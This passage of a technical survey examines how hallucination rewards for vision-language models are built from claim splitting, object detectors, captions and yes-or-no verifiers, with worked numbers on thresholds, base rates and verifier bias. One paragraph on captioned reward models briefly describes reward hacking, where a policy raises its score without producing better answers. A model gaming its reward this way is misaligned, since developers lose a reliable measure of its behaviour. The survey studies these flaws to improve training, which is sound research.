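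That correct reply also contains a negation, which a splitter can easily drop. None of the six worked examples in FaithScore's extraction prompt includes a negation, and the entity facts all have the form "There is a …" or "There are …". If the splitter drops the "no" from "There is no dog", a true statement becomes a false claim and is counted as a hallucination.

Yu and colleagues anticipate this problem in their second prompt, which tells the language model to keep words such as "no" and "not" when it turns a claim into a question. The result may be a question like "Is there no dog under the table?" The answer "no" could then mean either that there is no dog or that the claim is wrong, but RLAIF-V counts a claim as rejected whenever "no" is more probable than "yes". Asking "Is there a dog under the table?" and reversing the verdict would avoid the ambiguity.

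### Hedges and hidden errors

Hedged claims fall between description and interpretation. In one of FaithScore's labelled examples, "The image features a white bird" is descriptive and "which is likely a swan" is analytical, so FaithScore doesn't check the type of bird. ALOHa also leaves out hedged objects. Removing the hedge instead would keep the claim, but the policy would then get the same penalty for a wrong but cautious guess as for a confident error.

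RLAIF-V's instruction to exclude opinions doesn't clearly cover "likely a swan", which is a guess about something visible and not really an opinion. Different splitters could treat it differently, and the same splitter could vary between runs. The prompt in *The Warrant Gap* requires every qualifier to appear in some claim, which keeps the uncertainty, but the verifier then has to decide whether "The bird is likely a swan" is true when the bird is a goose.

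Analytical text can also contain visual claims, but FaithScore gives each sub-sentence a single label even if it mixes the two. In one of its examples, a sub-sentence about how the composition highlights a boy's focus "as he prepares to ride down the ramp" is labelled entirely analytical. Earlier sentences had already mentioned the boy and the ramp, so the check misses little. But if the example answer had introduced its dog with "The dog under the table makes the room feel cosy", the same labelling would have caused the check to miss the hallucination.

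The sentence about the deadline has a small version of this problem. The image doesn't show whether the woman has a deadline, but it may show whether she is working, and her laptop is some evidence that she is. RLAIF-V's prompt could in principle extract "The woman is working" and drop the rest, because it doesn't have to accept or reject whole sub-sentences. *TriQua* explicitly tells the language model to look for objective sentences "or parts of sentences".

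### How small a claim should be

The size of the claims changes the score even when the answer stays the same. Take the example at three levels of detail, without the deadline:

| Split | Claims | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| The ten claims above | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Every entity, attribute and relation separately | 16 | 4 | 25% |

The finest split lists eight entities (woman, sweater, table, laptop, cups, dog, map and wall), four attributes (the sweater is red, the number of cups, the dog is asleep and the map is framed) and four relations. As the claims get smaller, the number of errors goes up and their share goes down. A finer split would therefore lower a reward that penalises the number of errors and raise one that penalises their share.

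Splitting an answer into smaller claims makes each one easier to judge but gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. The arithmetic is the same as for CHAIR_s and long answers. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, an answer with no errors passes every check 86% of the time with three claims, 60% with ten and 44% with sixteen. The error rate should fall as the claims get simpler, and the best claim size depends on whether it falls fast enough to make up for the extra checks.

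Recent results from text fact-checking are mixed on whether splitting helps. *DecMetrics* (2025) splits statements into atomic claims and accepts a statement only if a source document supports all of them. Accuracy fell slightly, which the paper attributes to this strict rule, because splitting adds unimportant claims that are hard to verify. *CREDENCE* (2026) also finds evidence that splitting too finely adds noise. In its tests, splitting helped most on SciFact, a dataset of dense scientific claims that often combine two or three facts in one sentence. However, the paper is inconsistent about how it combines the verdicts. One passage describes a majority vote, while another says that one refuted claim refutes the whole statement. The example answer would be "supported" under the majority vote but "refuted" under the other rule.

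*The Warrant Gap* compares two ways of splitting a statement. One fills six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how), which breaks short statements into pieces too vague to check. The other avoids this problem by producing as many claims as the statement contains. FaithScore uses five categories, but its prompt allows ChatGPT to leave a category empty, so they aren't fixed slots.

These experiments checked text against text, so their numbers don't apply to images. Still, an image description is more like the SciFact claims than like short statements. The first sentence of the example contains seven of the ten claims, and a verifier that judged the sentence as a whole would have to either reject all seven or accept them all, including the incorrect red sweater.

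For training, consistent splitting may matter more than the exact size of the claims. Yu and colleagues compare two answers to the same prompt by their number of rejected claims, so a splitter that is always too fine or too coarse affects both answers. An inconsistent splitter can distort the comparison. Suppose two answers both mention the sleeping dog and are otherwise correct. If the language model turns this mention into one claim in the first answer and two in the second, the first answer has fewer rejected claims. The pair can then enter the training data with the first answer marked as better, although both contain the same hallucination.

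## Using annotations, detectors and written descriptions as evidence

A verifier can check each claim against the image or against a record of what the image contains. FaithScore, FGAIF and RLAIF-V show the image to a vision-language model. With a record, a simple lookup or a text-only judge can check the claim without the image. The record can be a list of objects from human annotators or a detector, or it can be a written description. All of these records are incomplete, and any gap or mistake in them can lead to a wrong reward.

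### Human object lists

Few datasets have object lists as thorough as COCO's. Yu and colleagues took the prompts for RLAIF-V from seven datasets, which include film scenes, photos of landmarks and images containing text. COCO's labels cover only some of these images, and a list of everyday objects is little help in checking the words on a shop sign.

Making new lists takes a lot of work, especially with a larger vocabulary. AMBER has only about 1,000 images, whereas CHAIR-DPO starts from roughly 665,000 training examples.

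Human annotators also miss objects. If the chair in the example photo is almost hidden behind the woman and the annotator overlooks it, a policy that correctly mentions the chair loses reward.

When an annotation and a model disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. *CLOSE* (2026), which presents a verifier for object hallucinations, reports that a single judge marked as present 4 of 20 words that the official annotation labelled absent. The paper concludes that its hallucination counts may be too low. This assumes the annotation is right, but the annotators could have missed some of the four objects.

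### How CHAIR-DPO makes its lists

Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, replace the annotators with a detector. Their method, CHAIR-DPO, takes images and questions from LLaVA-Instruct-665k, a dataset of conversations for training vision-language models. It works like this:

1. A detector called DETR-DC5-R101 searches the image for objects. It recognises only a fixed set of types, in this case COCO's.
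2. A program keeps the names of the types and ignores how many objects there are and where they are. Two cups become one entry, "cup".
3. The policy writes two answers to the same question, and the program finds the COCO objects in each answer using CHAIR's list of synonyms.
4. Any mentioned COCO object that is not on the detector's list counts as hallucinated.

The answer with the lower CHAIR_i becomes the better one in a preference pair. None of this requires human labels or a commercial model.

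The check still uses COCO's vocabulary, so it doesn't cover the map or the colour of the sweater. The lists also lack the human captions that CHAIR adds to COCO's labels, and Rohrbach and colleagues found that using labels alone inflates the measured hallucination rate, even when the labels come from people.

The dataset's own answers might have filled some of these gaps, but Compagnoni and colleagues discard them. That is probably wise, because GPT-4 wrote some of LLaVA's training conversations from captions and object positions without seeing the images. According to *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, these conversations don't always match the images.

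### Confidence thresholds

A detector gives every object it finds a confidence score, and the user decides how high the score must be for the object to count. Suppose a detector returns these scores for the example photo:

| Detected type | Score | What is really there |
|---|---|---|
| person | 0.99 | the woman |
| laptop | 0.96 | the laptop |
| dining table | 0.74 | the table |
| cup | 0.58 | one of the two cups |
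| chair | 0.35 | a chair, mostly hidden |
| dog | 0.28 | a shadow under the table |

With a threshold of 0.5, the chair drops off the list, so mentioning it counts as an error. With a threshold of 0.25, the list includes the chair but also the dog, so the sentence about the sleeping dog passes the check. A threshold of 0.3 gives the right list for this photo, but another photo might need a different value.

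Detector scores are also easy to misread as probabilities. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* that detectors mainly use these scores to rank candidate regions. A score of 0.35 therefore does not mean a 35% chance of a chair. Compagnoni and colleagues do not give a threshold in their account of CHAIR-DPO, although the threshold determines which of the policy's statements count as hallucinations.

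Small or partly hidden objects are the most likely to fall below any threshold, because only a few pixels or a fragment of them is visible. They are also the details that make a long description more useful than a short one. If the detector regularly misses them, the reward teaches the policy to leave them out.

### How many rejections are right

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong in most of its rejections, because most of the objects a policy mentions are real. If a policy's answers contained 1,000 object mentions, 10% of them hallucinated, a detector that missed 15% of real objects and falsely reported 5% of absent ones would reject 135 real objects and 95 hallucinated ones.

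The check rejects 95 of the 100 hallucinated mentions and 135 of the 900 correct ones, so only 95 of its 230 rejections (41%) are right.

In general, if h is the share of mentions that are hallucinated, m the share of real objects that the detector misses, and f the share of absent objects that it falsely reports, then

share of rejections that are right = h(1 − f) / [ h(1 − f) + (1 − h)m ]

The table applies this to the same detector as the policy's hallucination rate falls:

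| Hallucinated mentions | Hallucinations rejected | Correct mentions rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285 | 105 | 73% |
| 10% | 95 | 135 | 41% |
| 2% | 19 | 147 | 11% |

The same detector provides a less reliable training signal as the policy improves. For at least half of its rejections to be right, it can miss up to 10.6% of real objects when the hallucination rate is 10%, but only 1.9% when the rate is 2%.

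At the 2% rate, a rejection is still some evidence of hallucination, since a rejected mention is nearly six times as likely to be hallucinated as an average one. With enough examples, a policy could learn that hallucinated objects are penalized more than real ones if the detector's misses were random, but they are unlikely to be. A detector that misses a half-hidden chair in one photo will tend to miss similar chairs in others, and more data of the same kind won't correct that.

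Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes part of the error. When the evidence misses a chair that is in the image, the miss counts against both answers if they mention the chair equally often, but if only one mentions it, the other gains an advantage by leaving out something true.

The fall in accuracy matters most when training runs for several rounds. CHAIR-DPO labels all its pairs before training starts, so its data has the original model's hallucination rate. Compagnoni and colleagues suggest that developers could repeat the process with new answers from the trained model. In their tests on COCO photos, the strongest setting cut LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate per mention from 13.9% to 3.6%. With the hypothetical detector, the share of rejections that are correct would then drop from about 51% in the first round to 19% in the second.

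### Checking with two detectors

An open-vocabulary detector takes a text query, such as "framed map", and returns the image regions that match it best, each with a score. This removes the limit of 80 types, so a program can check almost any object an answer names. It also introduces a new kind of mistake, since the detector may find a reasonably good match for something that isn't there.

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) check two such detectors against each other. Their method, SENTINEL, has the policy write several candidates for the next sentence of a description. A parser turns each candidate into short relations such as (cat, sit on, chair). A program then keeps the nouns, except those for feelings, states and other things a detector can't locate.

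Two detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, then search for each remaining object. SENTINEL labels an object factual if both detectors find it and hallucinated if neither does. If they disagree, it treats the object as uncertain and ignores it. SENTINEL can then build preference pairs that favor a sentence with only factual objects over one with a hallucinated object.

To see how much the second detector helps, Peng and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on data from different detectors and measured how many of its responses contained a hallucinated object on Object HalBench:

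| Source of the labels | Responses with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| No training | 52.7% |
| OmDet | 19.3% |
| Grounding DINO | 14.3% |
| YOLO-World | 12.3% |
| Grounding DINO and YOLO-World | 6.6% |

OmDet did worst, and Peng and colleagues observe that it often reports objects that aren't in the image. The pair did far better than either detector alone. But Object HalBench only measures errors, so some of the improvement could come from naming fewer objects.

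Leaving out uncertain objects also reduced hallucinations. In a separate comparison, 4.3% of responses contained a hallucinated object when SENTINEL ignored uncertain cases, compared with 8.3% when it treated them as hallucinated and 10.3% when it treated them as factual. Peng and colleagues suspect that treating them as hallucinated adds noisy negative examples, while treating them as factual lets hallucinations into the text that later sentences build on.

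A rejected claim is more likely to be false if two detectors reject it. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the hypothetical one and makes its mistakes independently. Both would miss the same real object only 2.25% of the time. At a 10% hallucination rate, 82% of their joint rejections would be right, compared with 41% for one detector. At a 2% rate, 45% would be right, compared with 11%. Real detectors will do less well because tiny or half-hidden objects are hard for both of them.

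Cross-checking also discards data. In the hypothetical case, the detectors disagree about almost a quarter of all mentions. *CLOSE* applies a similar rule with two judges, who agreed that 6,686 items were present and 426 were absent, and disagreed about 277. The disagreements make up only 4% of all items, but 39% of the items that at least one judge considered absent. Leaving them out therefore removes few of the easy cases but many of the possible hallucinations.

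Running a second detector at least takes little time. When Peng and colleagues used Grounding DINO to filter sentences as a model generated them, detection accounted for very little of the extra time, most of which went into generating the additional sentences.

### Asking one detector four times

Ren and colleagues compare a single detector's results across different wordings of the same query. They note that an open-vocabulary detector can give quite different scores for "dog" and "a photo of dog", and that background textures or neighbouring objects sometimes produce a high score by accident. They expect the different wordings to produce detections in the same place when the object is real.

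Semantic-spatial agreement verification (SSAV) uses the detector OWL-ViT and four fixed wordings for each object. For a dog, these are "dog", "a photo of dog", "an image containing dog" and "dog in the scene".

1. SSAV takes the highest score for each query and averages the four. This is the semantic support, S_sem.
2. It takes the best box for each query and links any two boxes whose shared area is at least half of the total area they cover. The largest linked group is the likeliest location of the object.
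3. It calculates ρ, the share of the four queries in that group, and u, the average overlap between the group's boxes. If the group has only one box, u is 1/4.
4. It calculates d, which measures how clearly each query's best box beats its second-best one, averaged over the group. A tie gives 0.5.
5. It combines the results:

S_spa = ρ · u · d

S = √(S_sem · S_spa)

In an invented example, the laptop and the missing dog get the same average detection score. All four queries for the laptop lead to the laptop, while the four for the dog lead to four different places.

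| | Laptop | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| S_sem | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ρ | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| u | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| d | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| S_spa | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| S | 0.66 | 0.14 |

A threshold on the detection score alone could not separate the two. A threshold on S easily could.

Ren and colleagues used SSAV to correct model outputs, not for training. Removing unsupported objects from finished captions lowered CHAIR_s for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 49.4% to 32.8%. They also used SSAV to adjust the model's answers on POPE, a benchmark of yes-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.1% when the absent objects were ones that would fit the scene, but fell from 90.3% to 88.5% when they were random, possibly because SSAV rejected real objects with weak support.

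That second result would be a concern in a reward, because wrongly rejected real objects make the base-rate problem so severe. Four queries to the same detector also can't expose a mistake they all share. If the shadow under the table looks enough like a dog, the detector will return it for all four wordings.

### Text-only judges

A detector can find a sweater and a map, but its output doesn't directly show whether the woman is sitting or what a sign says. Written descriptions can include all of this, and a text-only judge can compare them with any claim, though how much it can decide depends on the text. The table shows the evidence the judge would have for four claims from the example, given COCO's labels, a single caption ("A woman works on a laptop at a table") or a thorough description of the photo.

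| Claim | COCO labels | One caption | Thorough description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sweater is red (false) | none | none | contradicts it |
| There is a dog (false) | contradict it, if the judge knows that annotators looked for dogs | none | contradicts it |
| There are two cups (true) | support cups, but not the number | none | supports it |
| A framed map hangs on the wall (true) | none | none | supports it |

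When the text omits a detail, the judge has the same difficulty as OpenCHAIR's, and whether the map and the dog pass depends on the judge's instructions.

Yu and colleagues blame this kind of gap for the errors of earlier benchmarks such as MMHal-Bench, which gives GPT-4 object labels and a human answer. They built their benchmark, RefoMB, around much fuller descriptions. It has 120 images from existing benchmarks, each with three instructions, and the tasks range from reading text to reasoning about relations between objects.

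GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, first describes the image in response to six prompts about different aspects of it. GPT-4 merges these responses into a draft. Human annotators add details and correct errors, and at least two graduate students verify the text. Each description goes through at least three rounds of changes and averages 706 words. To compare two answers, GPT-4 reads them along with the description and the instruction, then decides which answer has fewer hallucinations and which is more helpful.

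To compare MMHal-Bench and RefoMB, Yu and colleagues collected answers from six models, paired them up and drew 100 pairs from each benchmark. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4's verdict on 85 of the MMHal-Bench pairs and 96 of the RefoMB pairs.

The better descriptions are a plausible reason for the difference, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. GPT-4 compares two answers directly on RefoMB, while on MMHal-Bench it scores each answer separately and the scores are then compared. This produced 34 ties on MMHal-Bench and only 9 on RefoMB, and people may well disagree with a tie when they can see a difference. The annotator also saw each verdict before judging it, which could make agreement more likely on both benchmarks.

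Descriptions of this quality are practical for a benchmark with 120 images but much less so for training. RLAIF-V uses 4,000 prompts in each round. If each prompt had its own image, descriptions of the same length would total 2.8 million words, and people would have to check them all. Yu and colleagues use the text-only judge only for evaluation.

Training with a text-only judge therefore tends to need cheaper descriptions. Zhang and Gui (2024) work with video in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, where it is even harder for a judge to look at everything. They give a language model a detailed caption of the video, have it score answers to questions about the video, and train on the resulting preferences with DPO. They report better question answering after training, and scores that agree well with those of GPT-4V, which looks at video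 frames. This agreement shows that the caption is a workable substitute for the frames, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are correct, because GPT-4V also makes mistakes.

### Should the judge see the image?

Because of those mistakes, Yu and colleagues chose GPT-4 with a description over GPT-4V with the image. They write that GPT-4V hallucinates badly when it interprets images, and that in their experience it kept getting the existence and number of objects wrong. When people have already checked the description against the image, GPT-4 only has to compare texts.

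Whether this reason still holds depends on the judge. In the black-image test by Lee and colleagues, the image had little influence on GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts, and a good description would probably help such a judge a lot. Gemini 3 Pro did use the image, although it could still misread it.

Other recent work suggests that text remains useful even with strong judges. In *VisionThink*, language models judged better than vision-language models, though the correct answers were known. *ClaimDiff-RL* gave its Gemini 3 Pro judge human-written captions along with the test images.

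GPT-4V's failures are therefore no longer a good general reason to withhold the image from current judges. If an accurate description is available, giving the judge both the image and the description seems safest, because the description can correct the judge's perception and the image can fill in what the description leaves out.

### Adding captions to a reward model

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* used this combination in 2023. The reward model was a vision-language model with the same architecture as LLaVA, trained on 10,000 human comparisons that cost about $3,000. Crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break ties.

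A reward model that misses hallucinations allows reward hacking, in which a policy scores higher without producing answers that people prefer. New human comparisons might have helped, but they are expensive, and the developers doubted they would make the reward model much better at checking images.

The reward model is given extra text as evidence. For general questions about COCO photos, it reads five human captions alongside the image, the question and the answer. For questions from A-OKVQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about images, it reads three explanations that annotators wrote for the correct answer. It receives these texts both while learning from the human comparisons and while scoring the policy.

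In the example, a caption that mentions a blue sweater would make the error in "red sweater" much easier to notice. If no caption mentions the map, the reward model can still look for it in the image, which a text-only judge can't do. The captions improve the reward model's evidence, but the policy still receives one score for the whole answer, which doesn't identify the wrong claim.

The reward also includes two simple rules. One penalises wrong answers to yes-no and multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer is known. The other penalises length, because the developers found that this kind of training often made answers longer and that longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations. They report that the complete system achieved a 60% improvement over other models on MMHal-Bench, but it also had better fine-tuning data, so the figure doesn't show how much the captions contributed.

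## Asking a vision-language model to verify each claim

A vision-language model can check claims that no annotation or caption covers, because it takes the image itself as input. For the example photo, a program would send the model the photo with one claim at a time, such as "The sweater is red" or "A framed map hangs on the wall", and ask whether the claim is right. This makes it possible to check the claim about the map properly. However, the verifier's own hallucinations directly cause errors in the reward.

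### FaithScore's formula

With most verifiers, FaithScore presents the claim as a statement, asks "Is this statement right according to the image?" and requests a yes or no. Write e_1 to e_n for the facts in an answer and I for the image. The verdict s(e, I) is 1 if the verifier accepts the fact and 0 if it rejects it. Then

FaithScore = [ w_1 · s(e_1, I) + … + w_n · s(e_n, I) ] / n

The weights w can make some facts count for more than others, but Jing and colleagues set them all to 1, so the score is simply the share of facts that the verifier accepts. They also define a sentence-level version:

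FaithScore_S = 1 − S_h / S

Here S is the number of descriptive sub-sentences and S_h the number with at least one hallucination.

A perfect verifier would accept seven of the ten claims in the example, for a FaithScore of 0.7. The errors fall in two of the three descriptive sentences, so the sentence-level score is 0.33. One wrong verdict can change the sentence-level score a lot. If the verifier accepted the red sweater claim, FaithScore would rise to 0.8, but the sentence-level score would double to 0.67.

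### Seven verifiers

To choose a verifier, Jing and colleagues tested seven on facts from answers by LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two open vision-language models. They kept the 1,380 facts that all three annotators had labelled and took the majority vote as correct.

| Verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaVA | 67.17% |
| BLIP-2 (smaller version) | 77.97% |
| OFA-EM | 79.42% |
| OFA | 82.39% |
| BLIP-2 (larger version) | 82.83% |
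| mPLUG | 84.35% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.07% |

OFA-EM is a version of OFA with extra training in visual entailment, the task of deciding whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Jing and colleagues counted claims that the image left open as hallucinations. OFA-EM did slightly worse than ordinary OFA, which answered the yes-no question.

These accuracies look less impressive next to the share of facts that are true. The human scores for the two models' answers averaged 0.77 and 0.78. If those are shares of true facts, a program that always answered yes would be right about 78% of the time. It would beat LLaVA by a wide margin, match the smaller BLIP-2, and trail LLaVA-1.5 by only about seven points.

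Accuracy also hides which kind of mistake a verifier makes. Take two hypothetical verifiers and 1,000 claims, of which 780 are true:

| | Lenient verifier | Balanced verifier |
|---|---|---|
| True claims rejected | 39 | 117 |
| Hallucinations rejected (of 220) | 110 | 187 |
| Accuracy | 85.1% | 85.0% |
| Rejections that are right | 74% | 62% |

The lenient verifier misses half of the hallucinations, but its rejections are more reliable. During training, missing a hallucination mostly loses a chance to correct the policy, while wrongly rejecting a claim teaches the policy to avoid saying something true. A developer could therefore reasonably prefer the lenient verifier, at least early in training, and accuracy alone wouldn't help them choose.

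### Agreement with human scores

With LLaVA-1.5 as the verifier, FaithScore had a Pearson correlation of 48.2% with human judgements of the answers. The correlation was 16.8% for CHAIR and 19.8% for CLIP-Score, which measures the similarity between an image and a text without any reference.

The comparison favours FaithScore in one respect, because the human scores had the same format as FaithScore and covered colours, counts and relations, which CHAIR doesn't measure. Annotators marked the hallucinated facts in each answer, and the share they marked determined a score from 1 (all hallucinated) to 5 (none). The result is good evidence that CHAIR misses much of what is wrong with a long answer, but weaker evidence that people who simply read the answers would agree with FaithScore.

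Jing and colleagues also repeated the test with the facts that annotators had corrected, which removes most extraction errors:

| Verifier | Correlation with ChatGPT's facts | Correlation with annotators' facts |
|---|---|---|
| OFA-EM | 31.9% | 32.3% |
| BLIP-2 (larger version) | 41.8% | 45.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.2% | 58.5% |

Cleaner facts barely helped the weakest verifier but raised the best one's correlation by ten points, though it stayed below 60%. Some of the remaining gap comes from the coarse five-point scale and disagreement among the annotators, but verification errors probably explain a good part of it. At 11.3 facts per answer, an accuracy of 85% means about 1.7 wrong verdicts per answer. That is not much lower than the number of hallucinations, which is about 2.5 per answer if 22% of facts are false.

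### LLaVA-1.5 as verifier and contestant

Jing and colleagues chose LLaVA-1.5 as the verifier and used it to rank six open models, including LLaVA-1.5 itself. On a set of questions about 1,000 COCO photos, LLaVA-1.5 came first with 0.857, followed by LLaVA (0.836), InstructBLIP (0.809), mPLUG-Owl (0.717), MiniGPT-4 (0.571) and Multimodal-GPT (0.534).

A model that mistakes a shadow for a dog when it describes a photo may repeat the mistake when it checks the description. Its own answers would then score too high. The accuracy test can't rule this out, because its facts came from LLaVA and InstructBLIP, not LLaVA-1.5.

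Self-agreement could easily account for LLaVA-1.5's lead of 0.02 over LLaVA, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the gap of almost 0.29 to MiniGPT-4. GPT-4V and Gemini also scored higher than LLaVA-1.5 on the same questions (0.879 and 0.887), so using LLaVA-1.5 as the verifier doesn't automatically put it first. On a second dataset of short captions, LLaVA-1.5 led InstructBLIP by only 0.003. The bottom half of the ranking therefore looks sound, but the order of the top three open models doesn't. Scoring the answers again with mPLUG, which was less than a point behind LLaVA-1.5 in accuracy, would be a simple check.

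### RLAIF-V's yes-or-no questions

RLAIF-V's verifier receives the image and a question such as "Is the sweater red?" Yu and colleagues compare p_yes and p_no, the probabilities that it answers "yes" and "no", and reject the claim if p_no is larger. The rule ignores how far apart the two probabilities are, so a claim with p_no = 0.51 and p_yes = 0.49 counts as much as one with p_no = 0.99 and p_yes = 0.01.

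To measure the quality of the preference pairs built from these verdicts, Yu and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with them:

| Source of the preference pairs | Human agreement |
|---|---|
| Claim checks by LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% |
| VL-Feedback, a dataset of GPT-4V judgements | 92.3% |
| Claim checks by a smaller model, OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% |
| One overall score for each answer | 66.7% |

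Agreement here means that the evaluators considered the chosen answer at least as good as the other one, so ties count in the method's favour. If a share t of the pairs are ties, choosing at random gives an agreement of

t + (1 − t)/2

With a third of the pairs tied, guessing would score 66.7%, so the overall scores may have been no better than chance. The 96.7% means that people clearly preferred the rejected answer in about one pair in 30. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the chosen answer was better in all the others.

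The sample may also have been small. The three results from Yu and colleagues' own pairs are exact multiples of one thirtieth, which would fit 30 pairs per method. In that case, the larger and smaller verifiers would differ by two pairs, while claim checks and overall scores would differ by nine, which is harder to attribute to chance.

### Do short answers hallucinate less?

Jing and Du defend their verifier by pointing out that its verdicts are short. They rely on Jing and colleagues, who made the same argument for FaithScore.

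The case for verifying claims one at a time is partly convincing. In the FaithScore tests, InstructBLIP's score fell from 0.895 for answers that named one object to 0.662 for answers that named ten. Since FaithScore is the share of claims that the image supports, the individual claims became less reliable, not just more numerous. One hallucination in a long answer can lead to another, and a verifier that judges a single claim has no earlier text to mislead it.

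But this evidence comes from descriptions, so we can infer little from it about yes-or-no answers. Even among descriptions, length alone doesn't determine the score, since mPLUG-Owl tended to write short answers and still scored below three other models.

Jing and Du's own results include a more direct test. On POPE's yes-no questions about objects, the 7B version of LLaVA answered "yes" 99.2% of the time and was right in about half of the cases. When the same model wrote captions, only 9.1% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated. The two tasks aren't equally hard, because a captioning model chooses which objects to mention, while POPE also includes questions about absent objects. A verifier's task is more like POPE, since it has to judge objects that another model chose.

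LLaVA-1.5 is better but also tends to say "yes". In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested its 7B version on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". On three benchmarks, the model said "yes" more than 90% of the time, although "yes" was correct only about half the time. Two of these benchmarks ask about similar captions: SugarCrepe's differ only slightly, and Winoground's differ only in word order. Checking a claim can require similar distinctions, such as whether a sweater is red or blue, or whether a laptop is on a table or under it.

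Chan and colleagues then changed the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the output. In the last eight of its 32 layers, they took the weight that had gone to the system message and other text before the image and divided it between the image and the question. The model said "yes" less often, and the share of Winoground pairs with both answers correct more than doubled. Moving the weight to the question alone worked better than moving it to the image alone, so the problem seems to arise partly because the model gives too little weight to the claim. The change affected yes-or-no answers much more than other kinds of output. Short answers may avoid the errors that build up in long text but introduce a different type of error.

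These benchmarks are deliberately difficult, so the bias should be weaker on ordinary claims. It may even have been reversed in the FaithScore study, where the automatic scores for LLaVA and InstructBLIP were 0.70 and 0.72, about 0.07 below the human scores. This suggests that the pipeline rejected too many claims overall.

### Correcting the bias

A fixed correction towards "no" would be risky because the bias differs between models. According to *VaPR* (2025), versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on a benchmark of paired questions, but favoured "no" after preference training with the paper's method. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that text-only language models lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten frontier models on moral dilemmas and found biases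 in nearly every direction. It notes that a yes-no answer mixes the model's verdict with its preference for a particular word and for whichever option comes first.

Moral dilemmas are a long way from sweaters, but the paper's remedy of balancing the question forms should carry over. A program could ask "Is the sweater red?" and "Is the sweater a colour other than red?" and compute ℓ = log(p_yes / p_no) for each. If the visual evidence adds e to the first value and −e to the second, and the bias adds b to both, then

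(ℓ_claim − ℓ_opposite) / 2 = e

and the bias disappears. Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for the first question and 0.8 for the second, with "no" taking the rest. RLAIF-V's rule would accept the red sweater. The balanced version gives (0.41 − 1.39)/2 = −0.49 and rejects it. This doubles the number of checks and relies on the verifier to understand the opposite claim, which is easy to write for a colour and harder for "The woman is sitting at the table."

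A detector can also help check claims about objects. Ren and colleagues adjusted answers on POPE by using their detector-based score to shift the difference between the model's "yes" and "no" values.

### Leading questions

A yes-or-no question reveals the policy's claim to the verifier. "Is the dog asleep under the table?" also presupposes that there is a dog, so the verifier may check only where it is and what it is doing. An open question such as "What colour is the sweater?" doesn't suggest an answer, and a text-only judge could compare the reply with the claim. This comparison requires another model call and can introduce errors, for instance when the reply is "navy" and the claim is "blue".

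Recent verification prompts keep the closed format and add stricter instructions. Long and colleagues ask the verifier whether one named object is clearly visible and require the answer "supported" or "unsupported". The verifier must reject objects that are "only implied by context" or only probably present, and it cannot accept clothing just because a person is in the image. Small background objects still count if the verifier can identify them, so it should accept some of the details that object detectors miss.

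*IntroConformal* (2026) instead gives the verifier a list of claims about an image and describes five types of error: wrong objects, attributes, spatial relations, actions and numbers. Under its prompt, a wrong bird species counts as an error, but the verifier should also ignore minor distinctions between similar objects, so it could mark a caption that calls a goose a duck as either correct or wrong. Presenting the claims together saves time, but the verifier then sees the policy's other claims while judging each one.

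### Errors that policy and verifier share

If the verifier and the policy make an error for the same reason, better questions can't fix it. This is a concern for the main methods because their verifiers are closely related to their policies. FGAIF trains a LLaVA model with verdicts from LLaVA-1.5. RLAIF-V trains LLaVA-1.5 with verdicts from LLaVA-NeXT, and in another experiment OmniLMM 12B checks its own claims.

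Suppose a verifier detects 80% of the hallucinations in an unrelated model's answers but only 50% of those in a related model's. If the related model's answers contain 100 hallucinations and training removes every type the verifier detects, 50 remain. The verifier accepts all 50, so a metric that uses the same verifier would show no hallucinations. FGAIF's evaluation is open to a weaker form of this problem because one of its metrics, FaithScore, also used LLaVA-1.5 as its verifier. Jing and Du also report improvements on CHAIR and POPE, which are better evidence because they don't depend on LLaVA-1.5's outputs.

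Training OmniLMM 12B on its own verdicts reduced its hallucinations even in tests that didn't use those verdicts. On Object HalBench, which compares objects with human annotations, the share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. Yu and colleagues also found fewer hallucinations when people judged the responses.

A likely reason is that many hallucinations are inconsistent. The policy mentions a dog in one sample but not in another, and the same model may well answer no when prompted about the dog separately. The preference pair then trains the policy to write what it would answer when asked directly. This can't correct a consistent mistake. If the model takes the shadow for a dog every time, it accepts the dog in every answer, and no preference pair penalizes the mistake. If it reliably fails to recognise the framed map, training will teach it to stop mentioning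 maps.

Stable mistakes are most likely where an image contradicts a model's learned priors. *CounterCount* (2026) edits photos to create such images, including a car with six wheels and a giraffe with five heads. It pairs each of its 554 edited images with an ordinary counterpart and tests models on counting the parts. A policy that writes "four wheels" because cars usually have four needs a verifier without the same bias. Running the policy and the verifier on these pairs would show how often both fail on the same image.

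### How well current models verify

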